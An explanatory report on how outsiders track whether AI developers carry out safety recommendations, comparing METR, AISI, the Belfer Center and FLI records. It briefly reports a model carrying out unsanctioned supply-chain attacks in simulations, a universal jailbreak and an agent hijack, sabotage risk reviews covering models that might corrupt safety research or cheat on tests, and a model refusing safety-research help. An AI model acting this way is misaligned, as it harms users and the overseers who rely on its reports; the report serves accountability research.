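# Tracking whether AI developers carry out outside safety recommendations

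## What counts as carrying out a safety recommendation

A safety recommendation is a specific change that an outside body asks an AI developer to make in order to lower a risk. It may concern a model (blocking a particular attack), a test (rerunning it with better data) or the company itself (stopping executives from overruling the safety committee). The developer is usually free to refuse. Several kinds of organisation now make such recommendations to companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the public learns the results mostly from the companies. Anyone checking the companies' reports first needs to define "carried out", because people use the phrase for anything from a promise to an inspected change.

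### Who makes recommendations

Some evaluators work for the developer under contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. Outside teams test a model with their own methods, review OpenAI's methods, or, if they are experts in a field such as biology, try the model on tasks from that field and report how much it helped. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. They sign nondisclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI published require assessors to get its written approval before publishing. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked under such an agreement when it reviewed OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The experiments were meant to find out whether a malicious actor could retrain the model into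 something dangerous. METR sent 17 recommendations, most of them for better experiments, and marked six as urgent.

Governments have their own testers, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI says it aims to inform governments about AI's risks and help leading developers make their systems more secure. Both institutes depend on the companies for access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the work as voluntary and reports that the company gave both institutes access at various stages of development. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic later kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK testing before release, so AISI could not test the model while its safeguards could still be changed before launch.

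Academic groups and public indexes often work from the outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on public evidence and survey answers, and the institute published three or four "key recommendations" to each company, 30 in all. It asked OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and Meta to strengthen its protection of whistleblowers. The total slightly overstates the number of separate recommendations, because two of the three to xAI both ask the company to broaden its tests for dangerous capabilities and to tie its risk thresholds to binding safeguards. xAI could carry out both by doing the same work.

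Developers do more evaluation themselves than outsiders do. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 conference paper, traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the safety documents that developers publish with their models) and found that 68% were internal. Developers also funded some of the outside evaluators.

### Findings, recommendations and commitments

Many outside reports identify a risk but recommend no remedy. On 28 September 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with components that other people's software relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI could respond by retraining the model, adding a monitor, restricting who may use it, or disputing the simulation, but a finding alone doesn't specify an action to check that response against.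 When an evaluator recommends an action, it is possible to check whether the developer took it. METR asked OpenAI to run additional robustness checks on a particular biology test, and anyone with access to the experiments can tell whether OpenAI ran them.

Whether an evaluator produces a recommendation or only a finding depends partly on the job. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, notes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that a review of methods may result in "specific, actionable recommendations". An attempt to break a safeguard mostly produces a finding that the safeguard failed. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to recommend fixes for the problems the auditor found. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what outside evaluators should report, including the claim under test, the exact system, the budget and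 the checks on validity. The list does not include recommendations or follow-up, meaning any procedure for returning to a recommendation after making it.

A developer writes its own voluntary commitments, so it can weaken one and still keep the revised version. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. The institute responded by recommending that Anthropic reverse its retreat. Anthropic cannot reword an outside recommendation as it can its own pledges, but it never agreed to this one, so declining would break no promise.

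### From issue to effect

A recommendation can pass through six stages. An outside body issues it. The recipient answers it, then accepts it (says it will act), then reports it done. Someone other than the recipient verifies that claim against the evidence. Finally, the change lowers the risk that prompted the recommendation. Any of these stages can happen without the next.

A safety recommendation does not oblige a developer to act. *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says* describes how the Center for American Progress reviewed six large developers' public policies six months after making recommendations on generative AI. None of the six had made the changes. A developer can also limit which recommendations get issued. OpenAI told METR that it would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and with data it could obtain, which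 excluded slow and expensive requests before anyone began counting how many were carried out.

A developer's answer to a recommendation may only acknowledge receiving it. OpenAI, for example, aims to acknowledge reports of software vulnerabilities within three business days, and its security team then investigates whether the vulnerability is real. An answer may also be a refusal. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt. A reasoned refusal is arguably more useful than an acceptance with no date, because the body that issued the recommendation can dispute the reasons. An acceptance only states what the company intends to do. Staff leave and priorities change, and the retreat from the pause pledges suggests that a statement of intent binds a company only weakly, even when the company drafted it.

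When the recipient of a recommendation reports that it has finished, it usually also chooses how to label the result. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss has one list headed "Recommendations Implemented" and another headed "Recommendations Not Adopted". Publishing these lists lets outsiders check the labels, but the two headings leave no obvious place for recommendations that were only partly carried out. METR, working from OpenAI's published research, rated five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the other as partially addressed.

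The record for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, stops at "reported done". AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single attack that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. This was a finding rather than a recommendation, but the later stages are the same. OpenAI reported in the system card that it then made several updates to the safeguards. AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked because the version it received had a configuration problem, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Similarly, after CAISI found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates a computer for its user, OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

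Even a verified change may do little to reduce the risk. Other outside testers attacked GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak OpenAI had verified from their campaigns. That is good evidence that those jailbreaks were fixed, but it would take a new test to find out whether a fresh team could get through with another six hours. Some recommendations can't lower a risk directly. METR, for example, asked for graphs showing how results change as the model gets more computing time, which help people judge the model without changing it.

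The order is not strict, either. A developer can make a change without answering anyone. It may also have made the change before the recommendation arrived, and will then tend to reply "already done".

### One record, five percentages

Suppose a reviewer sends a developer 20 recommendations. The developer answers 16, accepts 12 and reports 10 as done. A checker then examines all 10 claims and confirms 7.

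| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | answered ÷ issued | 16/20 = 80% |
| Acceptance rate | accepted ÷ issued | 12/20 = 60% |
| Reported implementation rate | reported done ÷ issued | 10/20 = 50% |
| Verified implementation rate | verified done ÷ issued | 7/20 = 35% |
| Confirmation rate | verified done ÷ reported done | 7/10 = 70% |

All of these figures are correct, so the developer can quote the 80% and a critic can quote the 35%. The confirmation rate is easy to misread. It divides by the number of recommendations the developer claims to have carried out, so it measures how far to trust those claims, not how much the developer did. If the developer had claimed only the seven it could prove, its confirmation rate would have been 100%, but its verified implementation rate would still have been 35%. A developer that carried out one recommendation out of 20, and claimed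 only that one, would also have a confirmation rate of 100%.

How to count the three unconfirmed claims depends on why the checker didn't confirm them. If the checker looked and found the work undone, 35% is a fair measure of what happened. If the checker could not access the evidence, as AISI could not with the final version of GPT-5.5, the true share is between 35% and 50%. It could be higher still if the developer also carried out some of the ten recommendations it made no claim about.

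The rate also depends on how partial implementation is counted. If four of the seven confirmed changes were only half finished, the rate would be 35% if they count as done, 25% if each counts as half, and 15% if they don't count as done. None of these rates weights recommendations by importance, so seven changes of wording count as much as seven delayed launches. METR marks its urgent recommendations, so readers can calculate the same rates for those alone.

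### Why AI developers are hard to track

AI developers replace their models quickly. OpenAI described its repairs to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and by the end of October its *Deployment safety* page had documents for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra. Anyone checking on the repairs that autumn would have had to find out whether they had carried over to the newer models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and note that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders the access to test again. They propose checking each thing about as often as it changes, with governance checked once or twice a year and the behaviour of a live system checked continuously by machine. The same approach makes sense for following up on recommendations. Someone can check next year whether OpenAI's leadership still has its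 override, but a recommendation about a particular filter may be meaningless by then.

Much of the evidence is also confidential, some of it for good reason, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help people break it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. OpenAI's published contract terms treat the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Confidentiality can also limit what assessors publish about a developer's response to a recommendation. In discussing what OpenAI did about one recommendation, METR had compared a draft of OpenAI's research paper with the published version. OpenAI regards drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did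 so and said that its conclusions had not changed.

A developer can do exactly what an outsider recommended and leave no public trace. OpenAI, for example, asks people who report a vulnerability not to publicise the details while it works on a fix, and it keeps the report confidential too, which is sensible security practice. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) counted a response only where the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation and attributed it, so a fix made silently would not be counted. Counts of this kind therefore give a minimum for what companies did. It is also possible to credit a recommendation wrongly. If a new model refuses a request that the old one granted, the developer may have acted on a recommendation or retrained the model for some other reason, and the two look the same from outside.

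### What states can and cannot teach

Outside bodies have been evaluating frontier models for only a few years, and most of this testing is still voluntary, although the law has begun to place audit duties on some AI developers. There is a longer record of follow-up for states and public agencies, which have received recommendations for decades from United Nations committees, other governments, national auditors, accident investigators and coroners. In both cases, an outside body with little or no power to compel makes a recommendation, the recipient reports on its own progress, and the two may disagree about whether the recommendation has been carried out.

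States and AI companies differ as recipients of recommendations, though. A state that accepted a recommendation ten years ago can still be questioned about it, and the same laws and ministries can be inspected, while the AI model that prompted a recommendation may be gone within the year. A state that fails to act risks embarrassment before other states. Governments in democracies also answer to voters, and an opposition party or a newspaper can use a critical report against them. Companies answer to customers and investors, and risk losing contracts or getting worse insurance terms, since Brundage and colleagues expect insurers and government purchasers to favour developers that pass audits.

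It is unclear whether these differences make developers more or less likely than governments to carry out recommendations. A company can change a safeguard in a day, while a government may need years to pass a law, so developers might have higher implementation rates. But a company can also deny a tester access to its next model, and it has commercial reasons to keep its evidence private. A government's implementation rate of 50% is therefore a poor predictor of any developer's rate. Governments' records are better evidence of how far the reported rate falls when someone other than the recipient does the counting.

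## Surveys of AI developers' public responses to outside findings

Outsiders who want to know what AI developers have done about safety warnings mostly have to rely on what the companies publish. In November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler released a study of public responses to such warnings through Harvard's Belfer Center. They reviewed 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, and the researchers looked for public signs that companies or policymakers had acted on the worrying ones.

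### How the Belfer Center reached 86%

Many findings need no response, such as a test showing that a model can't do something dangerous. The researchers kept a finding only if it was adverse, came from an empirical test, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might amount to a credible hazard under frontier developers' published safety frameworks. That left 211 findings, about 19% of the total. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

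For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the mitigation publicly and explicitly credited the outside finding. Only 25 findings met all of these conditions, while 154 (86.0%) did not.

Taking the definition of a hazard from the developers' own frameworks was sensible, because a company can't easily dismiss a finding as trivial when its own policy classes that kind of risk as serious. But any gaps in the frameworks carry over into the count. One expert on the Future of Life Institute's 2026 review panel complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" in the companies' risk assessments. If the frameworks leave out chatbots that encourage self-harm, for example, a well-documented finding about self-harm could be excluded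 from the 211, regardless of how the company responded.

OpenAI's reported repair of ChatGPT Agent seems to meet every condition of the rule on responses: an outside finding, a specific fix and a public statement connecting the two. Its updates to GPT-5.5's safeguards are harder to classify, since someone would have to decide whether "several updates" is specific enough. Its answers to METR on gpt-oss would mostly not count, because improving an experiment is not a mitigation.

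The researchers also searched for effects on policy. They documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action. This 19% is not directly comparable with the companies' 14% because the two percentages have different denominators and policymakers' uptake is probably easier to see. A government document that draws on an evaluation will often cite it, while a company can patch a model without telling anyone.

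### Fixes without credit

The attribution rule leaves out silent fixes, so the study would have reported that 86% of findings (154 of 179) had no response whether developers had quietly fixed none of those 154 or all of them. If they had quietly fixed half, for example, 102 of the 179 findings (57%) would have been fixed.

Developers may leave out credit to outside testers for security reasons, but also for more ordinary ones. Several testers may have reported the same weakness. Retraining may remove a fault as a side effect, so nobody at the company connects the fix with the report. Brundage and colleagues also found that system cards frequently mention third-party evaluators only in the abstract, with little detail about methods. A company could describe a fix in such a card without naming the evaluator whose finding prompted it.

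Other parts of the method could also raise the figure. Companies had at most about three months to respond to a finding from August 2026 before the study appeared. The researchers also had to judge whether a response was "specific" and "proportionate", so a company that made a change they considered too small falls into the same 86% as one that did nothing.

The 14% may also overstate implementation, because the 25 credited responses rest on the companies' own public statements, possibly without anyone having checked that the mitigations worked. Contracts can also keep findings out of the count. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses reviews in which evaluators see a developer's nonpublic information, and warns about exit clauses that let the developer keep adverse findings from the public, so that readers learn only that a review took place. The 1,120 can't include those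 findings. Including them could raise or lower the 86%, since a company that keeps a finding private may fix it promptly or ignore it.

The 86% is therefore strong evidence about public accountability but weak evidence about safety, because it doesn't show how many of the 179 faults remain. For about six in seven serious findings, someone reading the public record can't tell whether the company did anything in response. That is a failing even if every fault is gone, because the evaluator doesn't know whether it is worth testing again, other developers can't learn from the repair, and customers can't tell a careful company from a careless one. The researchers claim only to have found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify.

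They propose giving companies a formal duty to respond. They compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. A duty to respond would remove much of the attribution problem, because the company would have to answer each finding individually.

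Another approach is to retest the product instead of relying on what the company says. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from face recognition. The Gender Shades audit had found that commercial face classifiers had high error rates on darker-skinned women, and it had named the companies. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini retested the products and found that the named companies had cut these errors substantially, while a company not named in the first audit had not.

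This retest didn't depend on company statements, so a fix counted in full even if the company never announced it. The unnamed company also served as a rough control, since its error should have fallen too if the whole industry had been improving. But one company is a weak control group. Frontier models are also harder to retest, because an old attack can fail on a new model while a slight variation of it still works.

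### Scores for the White House commitments

Other researchers have scored companies on promises the companies made themselves. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of faults (red-teaming), to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and to publish reports on what their models can and can't do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

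The White House had not defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers turned each of 30 excerpts from the text into a yes-or-no indicator. Only Google and Inflection passed the indicator for "empowering trust and safety teams", which required a company to identify such a team and to have documents indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

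Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator with a yes-or-no rubric, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole group settled the rest. This agreement was decent, since random scoring at the final pass rate of 53% would have produced agreement on about half of the pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement on the remaining pairs, almost a quarter of the total, to the ambiguous wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in the companies' documents.

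The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with four (13%). No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens to understand the technology. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies on zero. The results section gives 22.9% instead, because the introduction lists Palantir at 0% and the table of scores lists it at 100%. The overall average rounds to 53% with either score.

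These scores depend heavily on disclosure. A company got a zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public document from the company showing that it had met the indicator, so a company that followed a practice but did not disclose it scored the same as one that neglected it. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis, which they thought was fairer because each company then controls its own score. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish such information.

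Saying nothing about how model weights are protected can even be prudent. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could undermine it, but they point out that every security indicator was met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible. That is a fair reply to a company that published nothing, but the 17% is still not an estimate of how well companies guard their weights.

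The same doubt applies to the gap between the Frontier Model Forum's six members, which averaged 74%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 41%. The members may behave better or just publish more.

The scoring could also be generous. The average for marking AI-made content was 92%, largely because companies whose models produce no sound or pictures got full marks. The average for the eight companies whose models do was 84%. Companies that largely don't develop models got no such allowance on model weights, where several of them scored zero. Every company got credit for joining a forum for sharing information, because all 16 belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Meta got credit on protecting children because of its partnership with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and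 colleagues had decided to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them.

Some companies judged their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publicly releasing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report flaws, but had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems. The White House's wording was loose enough to allow both companies' interpretations. Anthropic has a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, which lets readers find the point of disagreement. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a report like this six months after making a commitment.

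Publishing more would not by itself let outsiders check what developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework 90% for its promises to share evaluation results, but 50% for replication by third parties. Anthropic had promised to release key materials but had not required anyone outside the company to repeat the tests.

### Recommendations in the AI Safety Index

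Unlike the other two groups of researchers, the Future of Life Institute tells each company what to change and then grades it again. For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. It also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Panel members then graded each company in the domains they knew, such as risk assessment or governance, and could add their reasons and recommendations. The institute's key recommendations have no deadlines.

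The index has included recommendations for long enough to compare editions. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave each company examples of how to "improve future scores with relatively modest effort", and it gave new advice in the Winter edition that December. Some of the advice is too vague to check, such as telling Meta to foster a culture that takes frontier risks more seriously. The ten recommendations below are more concrete, and the Summer 2026 edition contains enough information to judge whether companies followed them.

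| Recommendation | Edition | Company | Position in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Summer 2025 | Anthropic | Done |
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Summer 2025 | Google DeepMind | Partly done: some details or related policies available |
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Summer 2025 | Meta | Partly done: some details or related policies available |
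| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Summer 2025 | xAI | Not done |
| Publish a safety framework | Summer 2025 | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Not done |
| Publish a safety framework | Summer 2025 | DeepSeek | Not done |
| Raise the draft safety framework to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's | Summer 2025 | xAI | Partly done: published, but graded D against B- and C+ |
| Complete the index's survey | Winter 2025 | Meta | Done |
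| Complete the index's survey | Winter 2025 | DeepSeek | Not done |
| Complete the index's survey | Winter 2025 | Alibaba Cloud | Not done |

Companies fully carried out two of the ten recommendations, partly carried out three and left five undone. That is 20%, or 35% if a partial result counts as half. These ten were picked because they are easy to check, so they don't represent the whole list, and companies probably carried out a smaller share of the harder ones. For instance, both 2025 editions asked every company for a concrete plan to control the superhuman systems it hopes to build. In 2026 the panel still found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

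Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the clearest success. The institute recommended publication in July 2025, reported in December that Anthropic had promised to publish soon, and recorded the policy as public the following summer. It is easy to verify that the policy was published, but harder to know whether the index was the reason. The institute itself links the companies' newer safety frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU, and OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after press reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses.

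A published policy may also do little for whistleblowers. In 2026 even the leading companies scored at or near zero on parts of the process, such as standards for investigating complaints. The panel thought Meta's written policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. It could take that into account because the institute, unlike Wang and colleagues, uses investigative journalism as well as company documents.

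Meta's other success was completing the survey, which took little effort. Completion is also one of the index's 37 indicators, so a company can improve its score slightly by responding. xAI did not submit a response, its first failure to do so since the index began.

The institute doesn't systematically follow up on its recommendations. The Summer 2026 edition lists each company's "progress highlights" beside the new recommendations but doesn't show which earlier ones the company carried out, so readers have to compare the editions themselves. When a recommendation appears again, the panel presumably thinks the work is unfinished. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all advised to make their risk thresholds measurable, and they received similarly worded advice in July 2026.

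The reason is less clear when a recommendation disappears. By December 2025, the recommendations for xAI no longer included publishing a whistleblowing policy, and the item had not returned by the following summer, although xAI still had no published policy. The institute may have decided that other things mattered more at xAI, where the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But someone who read only the latest edition would not learn that xAI had yet to carry out the earlier recommendation.

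The panel's view of a company can also change for reasons that are hard to trace. In December 2025 the institute praised Meta for a framework with "clear thresholds". Seven months later it told Meta to make its thresholds measurable, and a reviewer described them as undisclosed. By then two of the eight panel members had left and a new one had joined. Either Meta's framework had worsened or the panel had read it differently.

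Grades are a poor substitute for following up each recommendation. Anthropic's overall score was 2.64 in Summer 2025, 2.67 in the winter and 2.66 in Summer 2026, so the total doesn't show that it adopted a new whistleblowing policy. Its grade for governance, the domain that includes whistleblowing, fell from A- to B over that year, but the institute also moved lobbying out of the domain in that time. OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03. The index's table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both give OpenAI a C, though one passage of the index still gives it a C+.

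The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it difficult to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Disclosure can even put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI was the only one of the nine companies to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models, and it admitted that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before broad internal use. The other eight companies did not receive that recommendation, and the public can't tell whether they needed it.

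## Reviews in which a developer's answer can be compared with the reviewer's

In a few cases, an AI developer and an outside reviewer have both published accounts of what the developer did about the same criticisms. Comparing the accounts shows where the two sides disagree. The fullest examples involve METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

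### The limits OpenAI set for its reviewers

OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b or add safeguards once it had released the weights, so it first retrained copies of the model as an attacker might. It then tested whether the copies reached "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, which is a danger threshold in its safety policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang as the outside reviewers of this method. They received a draft of OpenAI's research paper and some nonpublic details, and had an hour to question the paper's authors.

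OpenAI's guidelines required each recommendation to meet the limit of 14 business days, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and propose either additional tests or better elicitation, meaning ways to draw out the model's full dangerous capabilities. METR reports that an earlier version also allowed recommendations on mitigations, but that OpenAI then dropped that category. METR's list includes one mitigation, which METR marked as low priority and counts as not implemented.

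A short deadline is reasonable for a review of an experiment just before a launch, but the limits on the review left out some of the most important questions. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights at all. OpenAI also did not ask METR whether an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed could make the model dangerous.

### Two counts of the gpt-oss recommendations

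OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and reports acting on 11 of them (50%), including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. It gives a reason for refusing each of the other three urgent ones. One of these was to stop using a test called ProtocolQA in deciding whether a model was dangerous, since the test covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would have left a major gap. OpenAI gives no reasons in the model card for not acting on eight less urgent recommendations, although METR says OpenAI explained its refusals to METR directly.

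METR counts only its own 17 recommendations. It says OpenAI reported incorporating nine of them (53%), but the figures in METR's table add up to eight (47%): five of the seven on elicitation, two of the six additional tests, one of the three requests for information, and not the one mitigation. The six urgent recommendations suggest where the ninth might be. OpenAI doesn't say which reviewer made which recommendation, so the table below matches its entries to METR's by subject.

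| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's account | METR's account |
|---|---|---|
| Run more robustness checks on ProtocolQA | Implemented: checked for refusals, added training data, built a similar new test | Implemented: OpenAI fixed faults in the test and reran all models |
| Retrain on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Implemented: tried similar datasets in training | Implemented: OpenAI added lab protocols containing deliberate errors |
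| Plot how results change with more computing time, for biology and cyber tests | Implemented: added plots for both | Implemented: OpenAI provided plots for one test |
| Clarify assumptions about attackers with few resources | Implemented: added them to the paper | Implemented: the paper defines the threat model |
| Report refusal rates before and after retraining | Implemented: reported the rates and separated refusals from other failures | Implemented: the paper has several graphs and details of the method |
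| Give clear criteria for "High" capability and justify using ProtocolQA | Implemented: clarified the criteria and kept ProtocolQA | Partially addressed: OpenAI has not published clear criteria |

The labels in the two accounts differ only for the last recommendation, which concerns ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find the error in a laboratory procedure. o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a model's ProtocolQA score might decide whether OpenAI treated the model as dangerous. METR wanted to know what score would be too high.

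OpenAI explained why it used the test, which measured a skill its other tests could not, but it did not publish a threshold. It told METR that it makes decisions through "a holistic process" based on test results, threat models and safeguards. METR raised the point again after the paper came out, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR's label of "partially addressed" seems right, since OpenAI had given half of what METR asked for.

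METR had to cut its discussion of this recommendation at OpenAI's request, so the public has less evidence about it than METR wanted to give. OpenAI may have counted it among its nine while METR left it out, which would explain the gap of one. Neither organisation explains the gap, and they may instead have disagreed about one of the 11 less urgent recommendations.

METR counted its recommendation on plots as implemented, although it had asked for them for both biology and cyber tests and found them for only one test. A stricter checker would have called that partial too, leaving four of METR's six urgent recommendations, and seven of the 17, fully implemented. The two organisations also agree that OpenAI carried out the robustness checks, but they cite different work as evidence. METR mostly judged from the published paper, so its "implemented" means that the paper reported the work, not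 that METR inspected the data or repeated the experiments.

OpenAI's own figures also have gaps. It says it acted on 11 recommendations, but its list of implemented recommendations has 10 entries, perhaps because one entry covers two. It lists better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools or make several attempts) as implemented because it had tried picking the best of several attempts in its cyber tests, but it lists applying a similar method to every test as not adopted. These may be separate recommendations or two parts of one.

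Readers also cannot combine the two organisations' totals. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made the other five. But if METR marked six of the 12 urgent ones, SecureBio and Kang marked the other six, which is one more than they made. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests, including one that another reviewer marked as urgent and METR did not. A numbered list with the status of each recommendation would have resolved these questions.

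### How METR grades problems in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are about the danger that a model acting on its own could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by corrupting safety research. METR reads an unredacted version, asks questions and publishes a list of its disagreements, which it calls issues, and gives its recommendations separately.

METR grades each issue by its effect on the report's argument. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the key conclusion, and a critical issue probably would affect the key conclusion. METR's reviews from October 2025 to April 2026 contain no critical issues. The grades measure how well Anthropic argues its case, and only indirectly how dangerous its models are, so a badly argued report on a safe model could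 have many significant issues.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those 12 are new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were removed. METR credits Anthropic's revisions for many of the removals.

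The review also led Anthropic to correct one of its answers. METR had sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including one about whether training had put pressure on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised the report. METR then interviewed an employee who had not seen the company's answers, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a limited check, but the design is good because the employee couldn't simply repeat the official answers.

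### Reworded reports and changed practices

In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 twice, so readers can see what Anthropic changed in between. METR's first *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of 11 February. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, Anthropic shared a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed the revision under the same title.

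The February review has a new label, "Issue resolved by private correspondence", for objections that Anthropic answered privately with information that isn't in the report. For example, METR thought Anthropic should investigate why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR withdrew the issue after Anthropic told it something about the cause. The label lets readers know that METR had a concern and that Anthropic satisfied it, which is better than deleting the issue silently. But readers still don't know the cause, so they have to trust METR's judgement that the answer was good enough. METR sometimes had to trust Anthropic in turn, as when it withdrew another issue after Anthropic wrote that the model generally reasons openly about cheating on a test of impossible tasks.

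Anthropic's private answers to METR didn't always help its case. In one, the company said that an experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in the other experiments.

METR removed nine entries after the March revision:

| Label | February version | March version | Removed |
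|---|---|---|---|
| Significant issue | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Minor issue | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Resolved by private correspondence | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All nine were about the report's arguments or missing explanations, so Anthropic could resolve them by editing. One of the two significant issues was that the report traced dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it), although they could plausibly arise at other stages of training. The other was that the report didn't specify clearly enough which capabilities a model would need for sabotage. The private answer that METR removed from its list was a low test score, which Anthropic had now published in the report.

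After these edits, METR raised its rating of one of Anthropic's four main claims from "mostly agree" to "agree". Claude Opus 4.6 was the same model on both dates, so the rating rose because the argument improved, not because the model became safer. Better arguments are still useful because vague claims can't be tested.

Changing a practice, such as how the company trains or tests its models, is harder. The February and March reviews contain the same nine recommendations, most of which are for Anthropic to run new experiments or check its own procedures. Anthropic had only six days between receiving METR's draft and sharing its revision, so the unchanged list doesn't show that it refused. But METR does not record whether Anthropic accepted any of the nine, or give a status for its recommendations from October 2025. METR's gpt-oss review did include this information for OpenAI.

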